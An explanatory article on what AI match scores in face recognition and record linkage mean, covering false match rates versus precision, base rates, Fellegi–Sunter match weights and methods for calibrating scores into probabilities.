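# Calibration and error rates of AI match scores when humans act on them

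## What a match score is and the error rates it is confused with

A match score is a number that a computer system assigns to a pair of items to express how alike they are. The items may be two photographs of faces, two fingerprints, or two database rows that each hold a name, a date of birth and an address. Police officers use match scores to identify faces in security camera footage, border staff use them to check travellers against their passports, and election clerks use them to look for people who appear on the rolls twice. Matching database rows is called record linkage, or entity resolution, and means deciding which records, in one or several data sources, refer to the same person or thing. The operator is the person who reads the system's output and decides what to do.

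*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-recognition software, gives an example of a face search. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person (the probe) with a database of known faces (the gallery) and returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches for a person to review. The list in the example has eight entries, with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. The values look like placeholders (the first is pi), but even from real scores like these, an operator would learn only which candidates the software rates as more similar to the probe, not whether any of them is the same person.

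Operators easily confuse four quantities: the match score, the match probability, the false match rate and precision. The match score is the number the system outputs for a comparison, such as 3.142. The match probability is the probability that the two items belong to the same person, given the evidence and the base rate. The base rate is the share of true matches among the pairs the system compares or, in a search, the chance that the person is in the gallery at all. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold, the score at which the system starts to report a match. Precision is the share of reported matches that are true, and one minus precision is the false discovery rate.

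The FMR and precision are the two rates people most often confuse, because both seem to describe how often the system is wrong, but they have different denominators. The FMR is the fraction of all different-person pairs that the system flags, while precision is the fraction of all flagged pairs that are the same person.

### Scores have no common scale

Grother lists what four face-recognition algorithms made of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart.

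| Algorithm | Year | Score | FMR at that score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 2024 | 6803.72 | under 1 in 2,000,000 | strong match |
| Paravision | 2025 | 0.4118 | under 1 in 2,000,000 | strong match |
| Cogent Thales | 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | failed match |
| NEC | 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |

Paravision's score of 0.4118 is a strong match, while NEC's higher score of 0.562 is a failure. The scores can be compared only by using the fourth column, which gives the share of comparisons between different people that would score as high or higher. With the old Thales algorithm, nearly half of all comparisons between different people would score 2521 or higher.

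The scale of match scores can change between two versions of one product. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* reported that an earlier algorithm from the fingerprint vendor Innovatrics needed a threshold of 2,422,541 to keep false alarms to one search in a thousand, while the new one needs 0.916. A vendor could produce the same drop by rescaling the scores, with no change in accuracy, so the drop alone does not support the trade site's description of it as a major gain.

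Percentages cause more trouble because they look like probabilities. According to NACDL (2019), an expert's statement on the website of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, American police systems may show a score as a percentage ("Match 96.03%"), as a whole number out of an unknown total, or not at all, depending on each agency's settings. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a face-comparison service, Rekognition, that scores every pair from 0 to 100 and lets the customer set the threshold. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a description of the service as of October 2024, gives the results of an outside laboratory's test at a threshold of 95, with good-quality identity photographs. In the worst of six demographic groups, 99.99988% of the pairs of different people scored below the threshold, which is about one false match in 830,000 comparisons. A score of 95 therefore does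 not mean a 5% chance of error. The chance that a reported match is wrong is not one in 830,000 either, because it also depends on the base rate, and the test measured only the FMR.

AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* defines the similarity score as a measure of "how likely two faces in an image are the same person", which would be true only if the score were calibrated. A score is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of all pairs scored 0.9 are true matches. Putting scores on a scale from 0 to 100 does not calibrate them. A few lines after the definition, the document correctly warns that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match.

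### One pair, one search, two files

The simplest task is a one-to-one comparison, in which the system checks a person's claimed identity. Passport gates do this, as do phones that unlock to their owner's face. Grother notes that Apple puts the false match rate of Face ID at about one in a million. Nearly everyone at a passport gate is who they claim to be, so the base rate of true claims is very high.

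A one-to-many search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, without a claimed identity to check. At most one of those people is the right one, and quite possibly none of them is. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that in nearly all real searches the person may not be in the gallery. A first-time arrestee, for example, has no earlier mugshot to find. One of the few exceptions it gives is a cruise ship that has every passenger on file. The useful error rate here is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which counts searches instead of pairs. It is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold. At a given FMR, the FPIR usually rises as the gallery grows, because each added face is another chance of an accidental resemblance.

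Linking two whole files takes the most comparisons of the three tasks, because in principle the software compares every row of one file with every row of the other. With 1,000 people in each file, that makes 1,000,000 pairs. If 100 people appear in both files, 100 of those pairs are true matches and the other 999,900 are not.

### A fixed list or a threshold

An agency can set up a one-to-many search to return a fixed number of candidates regardless of score. This is the usual arrangement for investigations, as with Grother's list of eight. According to NACDL, the New York Police Department's system produced 200 or more possible matches per search. If the unknown person is not in the gallery, a list of eight contains eight wrong people, one of them ranked first with the highest score, and the operator alone has to reject them all. For this reason NIST puts the FPIR of the software at 100%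 in this mode. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) adds a second measure, selectivity, which is the average number of wrong candidates per search for someone who is not enrolled. With a fixed list and no threshold, selectivity equals the length of the list.

The alternative is a threshold. If Grother sets it at 3.0, the list of eight shrinks to the single candidate at 3.142. A threshold search can also return nobody, which is the correct result for most watch-list searches because few of the people who walk past are on the list. According to NIST's 2019 table of uses, people rarely review the output of watch-list searches but always review it in investigations.

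The threshold is a choice, however, and an operator may be able to change it. In another of Grother's examples, which he labels the Clearview AI version after the face-search company, the top three scores are 43.1, 42.8 and 16.26. At a threshold of 45, the search returns nothing. The operator then lowers the threshold to 42 and gets two leads from the same photographs.

Raising the threshold makes searches miss more true matches. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (UK National Physical Laboratory, 2025) measured this on the software behind face searches in the British Police National Database, with a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. With a threshold of 0.9, the right person came back in only 91.9% of those searches, so about 285 searches missed them. At that threshold, none of 3,914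 searches for people outside the gallery returned anybody. These were good photographs, mostly of cooperative volunteers, so both results would probably be worse with images from a shop camera.

An empty result is therefore weak evidence that someone is absent from the gallery. NIST's 2019 report says that in single comparisons too, a low score can come from two different faces or from a poor picture of the same face, and that developers do not build the algorithms to rule people out.

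Agencies often combine a maximum list length with a threshold. Fingerprint searches work the same way, and NIST tests them with the same error measures, requesting a list of 100 candidates.

### Why a 99.9% accurate system can be wrong nine times out of ten

Getting from error rates to the probability of a match takes Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, or a probability of 20%. The rule is:

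posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a match before anyone looks at the evidence, and they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the pair matches than if it does not. The posterior odds are the odds of a match given the evidence, and they convert directly into the match probability.

Take the two files of 1,000 people with 100 in common. Suppose the system catches 99% of the true matches and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the pairs that do not match. The result, rounded to whole pairs, is:

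| | Same person | Different people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of 1,099 flags, 99 are correct, a precision of about 9%. About ten of every eleven people an operator contacts because of a flag are the wrong person.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 0.099 to 1, a probability of 9%. The flag is strong evidence and raises the odds almost a thousandfold, but the prior odds were so low that the flag is still probably wrong.

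Record-linkage software usually does this calculation in logarithms. A match weight is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and the software adds the weights across a record's fields instead of multiplying the ratios. The flag here has a weight of about 10, and the base-2 logarithm of the prior odds is about −13.3. The total is about −3.3, and since zero means even odds, a match is still less likely than not.

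A vendor could truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate on non-matches, a figure known as specificity. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021), in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, warn that specificity is typically high and not very informative, because non-matching pairs far outnumber matching ones. Overall accuracy has the same defect. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 999,900 pairs in a million, or 99.99%, which is higher than the overall accuracy of the system in the example. Doidge and colleagues recommend looking at precision and at recall, the share of true matches that the system finds, which is 99% here.

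The 9% precision depends on the base rate as much as on the software. If half of the million pairs were true matches, the same system with the same FMR would have a precision of 99.9%. At the original base rate, the FMR would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 for about half the flags to be correct (99 true and 100 false). At an FMR of one in a million, there would be about one false flag for 99 true ones. So an FMR on a data sheet means little unless the reader also knows how many comparisons the system will make and how many of them could be true matches.

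Precision is also an average, and the match probability of a particular flagged pair can be far from it. Suppose 80 of the 99 true flags and 20 of the 1,000 false ones have very high scores. A pair in that top group has an 80% chance of being right, but only 19 of the other 999 flags (under 2%) are right. An operator who sees only the word "match" cannot tell the two groups apart. Doidge and colleagues call precision at a given match weight marginal precision, and they want data linkers to give these figures, or the weights, to the people who use the links.

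### From score to action

In Grother's diagram of a police search, the algorithm and the human reviewer together make up the system, and its false alarm rate depends on both. First, software computes a score from the features of a face or the fields of a record. A calibration step may then turn the score into a probability, or the owner may simply pick a threshold, often without knowing which past matches were true. The size of the database and the mix of people in it affect how many close non-matches turn up, which are items from a different person that look very like the probe.

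The operator sees a name with a number, a rank or a label next to it. In record linkage, people check the pairs whose scores are too uncertain to decide automatically, a step called clerical review. In a face search, the operator compares photographs and may show automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than one's own examination of the evidence warrants.

A match may lead to an arrest, a letter to a voter, a visit from an immigration agent, or no action. Garvie (2023), writing for American defence lawyers, reports that most police agencies treat a face match only as an investigative lead, not as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. The Michigan State Police print a notice in capitals at the top of their report form that the document is not a positive identification. The officer who receives the form still has to decide how much more evidence to collect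 before acting on the match.

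## How linkage systems compute a match score

Record-linkage software computes a match score by adding up evidence from names, dates and addresses, and anyone who can see the settings can check each term of the sum. The method began in Canada in 1959, when Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues described in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* using a computer to link 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 with the 114,471 marriages there between 1946 and 1955. They wanted to find out whether families with hereditary disease had more or fewer children than others. The certificates carried no common number, and about 10% of the true links for live births contained some discrepancy, such as a misspelt surname or a wrong birthplace.

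Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, turned the approach into a general theory in *Theory for Record Linkage*. In *Maximum entropy classification for record linkage*, Lee, Zhang and Kim (2020) call it the most popular method in practice, although they think it has serious flaws.

### Blocking

Newcombe and colleagues would have needed 3.9 billion comparisons to check every birth record against every marriage record. Linkage software avoids most of this work by blocking, which means comparing only records that share a key. Newcombe and colleagues converted the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name into phonetic codes (a letter and three digits), so that many spelling variants of a name got the same code. The computer then compared each birth only with the marriages that had the same two codes. Nearly 80% of the code pairs occurred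 only once in the marriage file, so there were usually very few marriages to compare with each birth.

The drawback is that two records of the same person never get a score if their keys differ. The group estimated that the computer found 98.3% of the possible links and that 0.7% of the links it made were spurious. Almost all the missed links, 1.6% of the total, were missed because a spelling difference had changed one of the codes. The group calculated that re-sorting the files and ignoring one code at a time would cut this loss to about 0.16%. Current systems often do the same, running several passes with different keys.

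### Comparing fields

For each pair that survives blocking, the software compares the fields one by one and classifies each comparison, for example as same, similar, different or missing. Many programs compare names with the Jaro–Winkler measure, which runs from 0 to 1. It is based on how many characters two strings share and is higher when they begin the same way. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai, in *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*, use cut-offs of 0.88 and 0.94, so Smith and Smithson count as similar, and Smith and Martinez as different.

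Each field needs two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person, and the u-probability is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's free linkage program, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Birth dates have a high m if clerks type them carefully, and a low u because there are many possible dates. Sex has a u of about one half, so agreement on it is very weak evidence of a match.

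If the field agrees, the likelihood ratio is m/u. If it disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally well below 1 and counts against a match. The logarithm of the ratio is the field's match weight. A missing value gets a weight of zero because it is no evidence either way. Partial agreement gets its own ratio, calculated in the same way. In an example from LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, 5% of true matches and 0.05% of other pairs have surnames that differ by one letter, so a one-letter difference multiplies the odds of a match by 100.

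### A worked example

Suppose an agency links two files that each list the same million people. Only a million of the trillion possible pairs are true matches, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen pair matches is 1 in 1,000,000. The agency compares three fields.

| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.57 | −4.31 |
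| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.00004 | 24,500 | +14.58 | −5.64 |

The total weight is the base-2 logarithm of the prior odds plus the weights of the fields. The prior contributes −19.93. For two records that agree on all three fields:

−19.93 + 6.57 + 9.89 + 14.58 = 11.11

A total weight of 11.11 gives odds of 2^11.11, or about 2,200 to 1, that the records match. The software converts any total weight W into a match probability with the formula 2^W / (1 + 2^W), which gives 0.9995 here. A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, a total of 3 about 90% and a total of 7 about 99%.

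A table of agreement patterns shows what the agency would find among its trillion pairs.

| What agrees | True matches | Pairs of different people | Odds of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields | 884,450 | 400 | 2,200 to 1 |
| Surname and birth date | 46,550 | 39,600 | 1.2 to 1 |
| First name and birth date | 46,550 | 399,600 | 1 to 8.6 |
| First name and surname | 18,050 | about 10 million | 1 to 554 |
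| One field or none | 4,400 | about a trillion | negligible |

Two records with the same full name and different birth dates have a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 in favour of a match. But 554 out of 555 such pairs belong to different people, because so many people in files this size share a name.

Blocking on surname would leave about a billion of the trillion pairs. It would discard the 50,000 true matches with different surnames, but most of the discarded pairs are non-matches, so the prior would rise to about 1 in 1,050. Surname agreement would then add no evidence, because every remaining pair has it, and the odds of a match given full agreement would still be 2,200 to 1.

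### Two thresholds and what is optimal about them

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions: link, non-link and possible link. The software links pairs that score above an upper threshold and rejects pairs that score below a lower one. People check the pairs in between, in the clerical review described in the previous section. IWeb's *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, a manual for Arizona's immunisation registry, lists the same three outcomes as match, non-match and unsure.

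Their main result concerns how to choose the middle group. The system's owner first fixes two error rates: the false match rate and the share of true matches that the system may reject. Then the owner

1. lists every possible agreement pattern in order of its likelihood ratio, highest first;
2. links patterns from the top of the list until the false match rate reaches its limit;
3. rejects patterns from the bottom until the share of rejected true matches reaches its limit;
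4. sends whatever remains to clerical review.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided. A pattern with a higher ratio brings in more true matches for each false one, so replacing it with a pattern further down the list cannot improve the rule. If the owner in the example tolerates a false match rate of 4 in 10 billion and the rejection of 6.9% of true matches, the software links the pairs that agree on everything. Reviewers get the 86,150 pairs that agree on surname and birth date only, and the rest are non-links.

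The proof assumes that m and u are correct, and it takes the choice of fields as given, so a system with an extra field could easily do better. It also leaves out the prior probability that a pair is a match. Both error rates are conditional on whether the pair is really a match, and Fellegi and Sunter pointed out that the result would change if the aim were to minimise the total number of mistakes. If the two files had only 1,000 people in common, the same rule with the same false match rate would still be optimal in their sense, but it would link about 884 true pairs and 400 false ones, a precision of 69% instead of 99.95%.

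They also point out in their paper that the rule uses only the order of the pairs, so any number that rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises would work equally well. They chose the logarithm because logarithms are convenient to add.

In practice, people choose the thresholds rather than deriving them from a theorem. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), a review of the field, calls this choice subjective and says that it rests on manual review of pairs or on measures of linkage quality at different settings. Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, doubts that reviewers can do better than the weight unless they bring new data to the pair. That seems right for a reviewer who sees only the same three fields. Newcombe and colleagues brought new data to pairs with odds between 1,000 to 1 against and 1,000 to 1 in favour by going back to the original registration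 forms and comparing the full Christian names, which the computer did not have.

### When the fields are not independent

Adding weights is valid only if the fields are conditionally independent, meaning that among matching pairs, and separately among non-matching pairs, agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another. Splink's *Training rationale* says this is "rarely true in practice". First names and surnames both vary with ethnicity, as Resnick notes, so two strangers who share a surname are more likely than other strangers to share a first name. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the example of Mohammed Khan, a relatively common full name although neither part of it is frequent in the data. The problem is worse for addresses, because a postcode almost fully determines the city, according to Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, so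 a system that scores both counts the same evidence twice.

In the worked example, suppose that among different people who share a surname, the chance of also sharing a first name is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The likelihood ratio for the first name falls from 95 to 9.5, and its weight from 6.57 to 3.25. The odds for a pair that agrees on everything fall from about 2,200 to 1 to about 220 to 1, so the chance of error rises tenfold. Among the roughly one trillion pairs of different people, 4,000 now agree on all three fields, instead of the 400 the model predicts. The software still reports 2,200 to 1 because its settings still contain the 0.01. If the agency links automatically at odds of 1,000 to 1 or higher, the software will link these pairs when it should send them to a reviewer.

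How much damage this does in real files is disputed. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be "quite robust" if the files held enough identifying information, and Lee and colleagues cite work by William Winkler in the 1990s that supports them. Enamorado and colleagues cite several other studies that found unsatisfactory results when the assumption failed. *CVPL* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether outsiders can re-link data altered for privacy, reports a bad recent case. On tables that kept the correlations between columns, the Fellegi–Sunter method had a linkage rate of 93% and a precision of 13%. Deliberately altered records are harder to link than ordinary ones.

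Part of the disagreement may be about whether the links or the probabilities should be robust. In the worked example, the correlation does not change the order of the patterns, and a system that links only pairs with full agreement makes the same links as before. But the stated odds are wrong by a factor of ten. Robust links therefore do not show that the probabilities are robust, and Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence the weights lose their meaning as probabilities.

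The simplest fix is to treat the full name as one field. Its u would be 0.0001 here, giving the correct odds of 220 to 1. Resnick instead keeps the fields separate and adds a correction factor for each pair of fields that agree. With four fields, this adds six numbers to estimate.

The usual way of fitting the model also assumes that pairs are independent of each other. Lee and colleagues object that this cannot hold when two pairs share a record. A birth that belongs to one marriage cannot also belong to another, but the model scores each pair separately, so one record can end up in several links. Software usually deals with this in a later step that the theory does not cover. Newcombe's group met an awkward version of the problem when two brothers married two sisters, so that both couples had the same pair of surnames.

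### Estimating m and u

An agency rarely has pairs whose true match status it knows, so it has to estimate the probabilities from the files themselves. Fellegi and Sunter showed that with three independent fields, the observed rates of agreement give seven equations, which can be solved for the seven unknowns (an m and a u for each field, and the number of matches).

Most current software uses expectation–maximisation (EM) instead. The program starts from rough guesses for the prior and for every m and u, and uses them to compute a match probability for each pair. It then counts a pair at 54%, for example, as 0.54 of a match and 0.46 of a non-match. It calculates a new prior and new m and u values from these fractional counts. The new m for surname, for instance, is the share of fractional matches whose surnames agree. The program repeats both calculations until the values stop changing.

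EM needs no labelled pairs, so it does not check its results against known matches. It fits two groups of pairs to the agreement patterns, assuming that the fields are independent. In a file with many relatives who share a surname and address, some of the pairs it counts as matches could well be different members of the same family. It can also converge on a local optimum instead of the best overall solution.

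Splink's developers use EM only to estimate the m-probabilities. They estimate u by comparing random pairs of records, since two random records from a large file almost never belong to the same person. For the prior, the user writes strict rules that should catch most true matches, such as identical name and birth date, and guesses what share the rules miss. A poor guess has little effect. In their example, guessing 60% or 95% when the truth is 80% changes the prior odds by about a third at most. EM then runs on blocked pairs, because even a billion random pairs might contain only a thousand matches. At least two runs with different blocking keys are needed, because a run that blocks on surname cannot estimate the m for surname.

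#### Rare and common values

A single u for surname is an average over all surnames. LIMSWiki puts the chance that an unrelated record contains a given surname at 1% for Smith and 1 in 100,000 for Lebowski. With those figures in the worked example, the odds for full agreement would be about 220 to 1 for two Smiths and 220,000 to 1 for two Lebowskis. A system that uses the average for every surname therefore overstates the evidence for a match between people with a common one.

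A term-frequency adjustment gives more weight to agreement on a rare value than on a common one. The idea is as old as probabilistic linkage. Newcombe's group gave more weight to agreement on a couple's birthplaces when they were Switzerland and New Zealand than when they were British Columbia. Splink adds the adjustment as a separate term in the sum of match weights, based on how often the value occurs in the files. The adjustment needs a limit because many very rare values are typing errors. Without one, two records that both contain "Siohban", a misspelling of Siobhan, would get a very large weight. Splink lets the user limit the adjustment by setting a minimum frequency, for example 1 in 1,000.

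#### Splink and fastLink

fastLink, a package for the statistics language R, comes from Enamorado and colleagues. They used it to merge two American voter files of more than 160 million records each, first within states and then between them. It found a link for about 95% of voters, roughly 30 percentage points more than exact matching did, though this figure counts links and not correct links. The package also uses the fitted model to estimate how many of its own links are false.

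Splink implements the same mathematics in Python. Robin Linacre, its lead author, wrote in Real World Data Science in 2023 that fastLink could not handle more than a few hundred thousand records, which is hard to reconcile with the voter files unless he meant a single run on unsplit data. He reported that Splink links a million records on a laptop in about a minute and had been downloaded more than seven million times. Splink can chart how much each field contributes to the score for any pair of records. In one example in its guide, birth date and city count against a match, but the pair still reaches 0.999 because of the names and email address.

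### Scores between 0 and 1

Linacre describes Splink's output as a number between 0 and 1 that one can "loosely" interpret as a probability. Other systems use the same range for different quantities. MDMbox, a product of the health-software company Health Samurai, converts its match weight into a score with nearly the same formula as Splink's, but leaves out the prior, which amounts to assuming that half of all pairs are matches. The two records with the same full name and different birth dates would score 0.9994 under this formula, although their true match probability is 0.2%. The company's manual tells users to treat the score as a ranking. Babel Street, which sells name-matching software, takes a weighted average of the similarities between the parts of two names and then applies penalties, so its score is not a probability.

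Machine-learning matchers also produce match scores. If labelled pairs exist, a developer can fine-tune a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) by training it further on those pairs. The model takes both records as one passage of text and outputs a number z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts to a score between 0 and 1. The model can learn that Bob is short for Robert without a hand-written rule, but it has no list of match weights to inspect.

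The sigmoid score also depends on the mix of pairs in training. Suppose half the training pairs were matches and the model is perfectly calibrated on them, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a pair is a match. If only 1 in 1,000 pairs in use is a match, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability under 1%. The developer can correct for this, but only with an estimate of the base rate in use.

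A general-purpose large language model can compare records without being trained on pairs. The user pastes in two records and asks whether they belong to the same person. If the model answers only yes or no, there is no threshold to adjust. The user can also ask for a confidence from 0 to 100, but the model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and rewording the question can change it. The answer also doesn't reflect the number of pairs being compared unless the user includes the base rate in the question. Only a test on pairs whose true match status is known can show whether these confidence figures are calibrated.

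### Faces

Face-recognition software finds and aligns the face in a photograph, and a neural network converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that Grother also calls a template or feature vector. Developers train the network so that photographs of the same person produce lists close together and photographs of different people produce lists far apart. The score measures how close two lists are. No single number in the list represents the nose or the distance between the eyes, so an operator cannot go through the score item by item, as they can with the field weights of a linked record.

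Each developer chooses its own network and its own measure of closeness. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1, but a company can multiply or stretch it. Companies don't need to use the same scale because, as Fellegi and Sunter remarked, any transformation that preserves the order of the pairs also preserves the system's accuracy. The two photographs of John Lennon could therefore be a strong match at 6803.72 in one algorithm and at 0.4118 in another.

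Thresholds also differ widely between algorithms. In Grother's slides, an Innovatrics algorithm reaches a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000 at a threshold of 30.7, while another company's algorithm reaches the same rate at 228.3. An agency that replaces its software but keeps the old threshold no longer knows its false match rate, and has to reset the threshold using tests of the new algorithm.

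Even within one algorithm, the same score can be weaker evidence when the photographs are poor. A missing field in a linked record adds nothing to the total, but missing detail in a face image can raise the score. Grother shows a 32 by 24 pixel image getting a high score against an image of a different person, and he reports that false matches also become more frequent as the head turns away from the camera.

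## Calibration: turning a score into a probability

Learning what a match score means as a probability requires collecting pairs whose true status is known, sorting them by score and finding the share of true matches at each level. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, reprints a 1920 table that does the same for 123 rain forecasts, sorted by their stated probability. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, a share of 23%, so those forecasts were about right. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a share of 53%, so those were too low. A single case can't show whether a probability was right, because it either rains or it doesn't, just as a pair of faces scored at 0.9 either matches or doesn't.

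### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram is a graph of such a table. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability, cut into ranges called bins, and the vertical axis shows the share of cases in each bin that came true. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident system gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, and an underconfident one gives probabilities too close to the middle.

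Two numbers summarise the diagram. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with more weight on bins that hold more pairs. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define both, and for a matcher the formulas are:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |m_b − s_b|

MCE = max |m_b − s_b|

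Here n is the number of pairs and n_b the number in bin b. Within that bin, m_b is the share of true matches and s_b is the average score.

If each of the 1920 forecasts counts as the midpoint of its bin, their ECE is 0.049, so they were off by about five percentage points on average. Their MCE is 0.15, which comes from the only forecast between 80% and 89%, when it did rain. An MCE often comes from a bin with only one or two cases, and then it is weak evidence about the system.

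Both numbers also depend on how many bins the analyst chooses. Wide bins let overestimates and underestimates cancel out, while narrow bins hold too few cases to estimate the share of true matches reliably.

### Repairing the scores

Most calibration methods convert the score after the matcher has produced it. A developer sets aside labelled pairs that the matcher did not train on, fits a conversion to them and applies it to new pairs. Neural networks tend to need this conversion. Guo and colleagues found that a newer image-recognition network was more accurate than an older one but far more overconfident. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can still reduce the error penalty it is trained to minimize by raising its confidence, so confidence can keep growing after accuracy stops improving.

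Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a and b, to the raw output z:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The raw score can be any number, whether a face score of 6803.72 or a score between 0 and 1. The slope a sets how fast the probability rises with the score, and b moves the whole curve left or right.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, the temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z/T))

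Here z is the log-odds of the original score, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. At T = 2.24, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.89 and a score of 0.999 becomes 0.96, while 0.5 does not change. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method, and notes that the best temperature is typically above 1 because deep classifiers are commonly overconfident.

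Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises but can otherwise take any shape. Each pair's probability is the share of true matches among the labelled pairs on its step. This lets the method correct many patterns of error, but *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) warns that it can overfit small samples. For example, if the 15 highest-scoring labelled pairs all happen to be matches, it will give a probability of 100% to every later pair in that score range.

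An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained models, so that mistakes specific to one model partly cancel out. Monte Carlo dropout is a version that takes less computation. It uses a single model and scores each pair several times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time.

Silva Filho and colleagues point out that fitting a logistic curve directly to scores that are already calibrated will decalibrate them, because no setting of the curve's two parameters leaves every score between 0 and 1 unchanged. Fitting the curve to the log-odds avoids this problem, because setting a = 1 and b = 0 then leaves the scores unchanged.

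Converting scores to probabilities without changing the order of the pairs, as Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression do, doesn't make the matcher more accurate. An agency that wants fewer false matches without missing more true ones needs a better matcher. Calibration lets the agency choose a threshold it can justify. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if a false match is four times as bad as a missed match, the best threshold is a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. This rule works only if 80% of the pairs given a probability of 0.8 are true matches.

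### A test on six matching benchmarks

Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, measured these errors and tested three ways to reduce them in RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019. They added an output layer that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, fine-tuned the model on labelled pairs from six data sets, and averaged five runs per data set, each from a different random starting point. The two "dirty" data sets contain the same records as their clean versions, but with a 50% chance that a value is in the wrong field.

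| Data set | Test pairs | Matches | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy (products) | 1,916 | 10.75% | 0.0193 | 0.0147 | 0.93 |
| DBLP-ACM (citations) | 2,473 | 18% | 0.0041 | 0.0036 | 0.78 |
| DBLP-ACM, dirty | 2,473 | 18% | 0.0043 | 0.0038 | 0.69 |
| iTunes-Amazon (songs) | 109 | 28% | 0.0391 | 0.0352 | 0.31 |
| iTunes-Amazon, dirty | 109 | 28% | 0.0410 | 0.0377 | 0.35 |
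| Company | 22,503 | 25% | 0.0552 | 0.0424 | 0.54 |

The MCE column shows values before any correction. The baseline errors look small, at half a percentage point for the citations and about five and a half points for the companies. The scores were mostly overconfident. For each run, the group tried temperatures from 0.1 to 10 on separate validation pairs and kept the one with the lowest ECE. The average chosen temperature was 2.24 for Abt-Buy, between 1.6 and 1.8 for the songs and companies, and about 1 for the citations, which needed almost no correction.

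Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on all six data sets, by 8% to 24%, and the drop was statistically significant on four. It did not reliably lower the maximum calibration error (MCE). On Abt-Buy, where the ECE fell most, the root mean square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight, rose from 0.056 to 0.063. The researchers had chosen the temperature to minimise the average gap, and the larger gaps grew. They recommend that users decide which kind of error matters before choosing a temperature.

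The other two repairs helped less. Monte Carlo dropout almost never changed the ECE significantly, and it slightly reduced accuracy on Abt-Buy. Ensembles lowered the ECE on Abt-Buy and the clean songs, but the MCE on those songs rose from 0.31 to 0.69. The ensemble members shared one RoBERTa model and differed only in the last layers, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Fully separate models might do better, but they would need several times the compute.

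None of these data sets contains records of people. The song data has only 109 test pairs, so a single wrong answer changes the error rate by almost a percentage point, and the small differences there mean little.

### What a low average can hide

RoBERTa gave nearly every pair a score close to 0 or 1, even on the company data, where it made many errors. The ECE therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model did at the two ends of the scale. The largest gaps were in the bins between them, which held few pairs. A gap as large as the MCE of 0.93 can come from a single true match with a score of 0.05, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model was wildly wrong. The MCE gives too much weight to a handful of pairs that barely affect the ECE.

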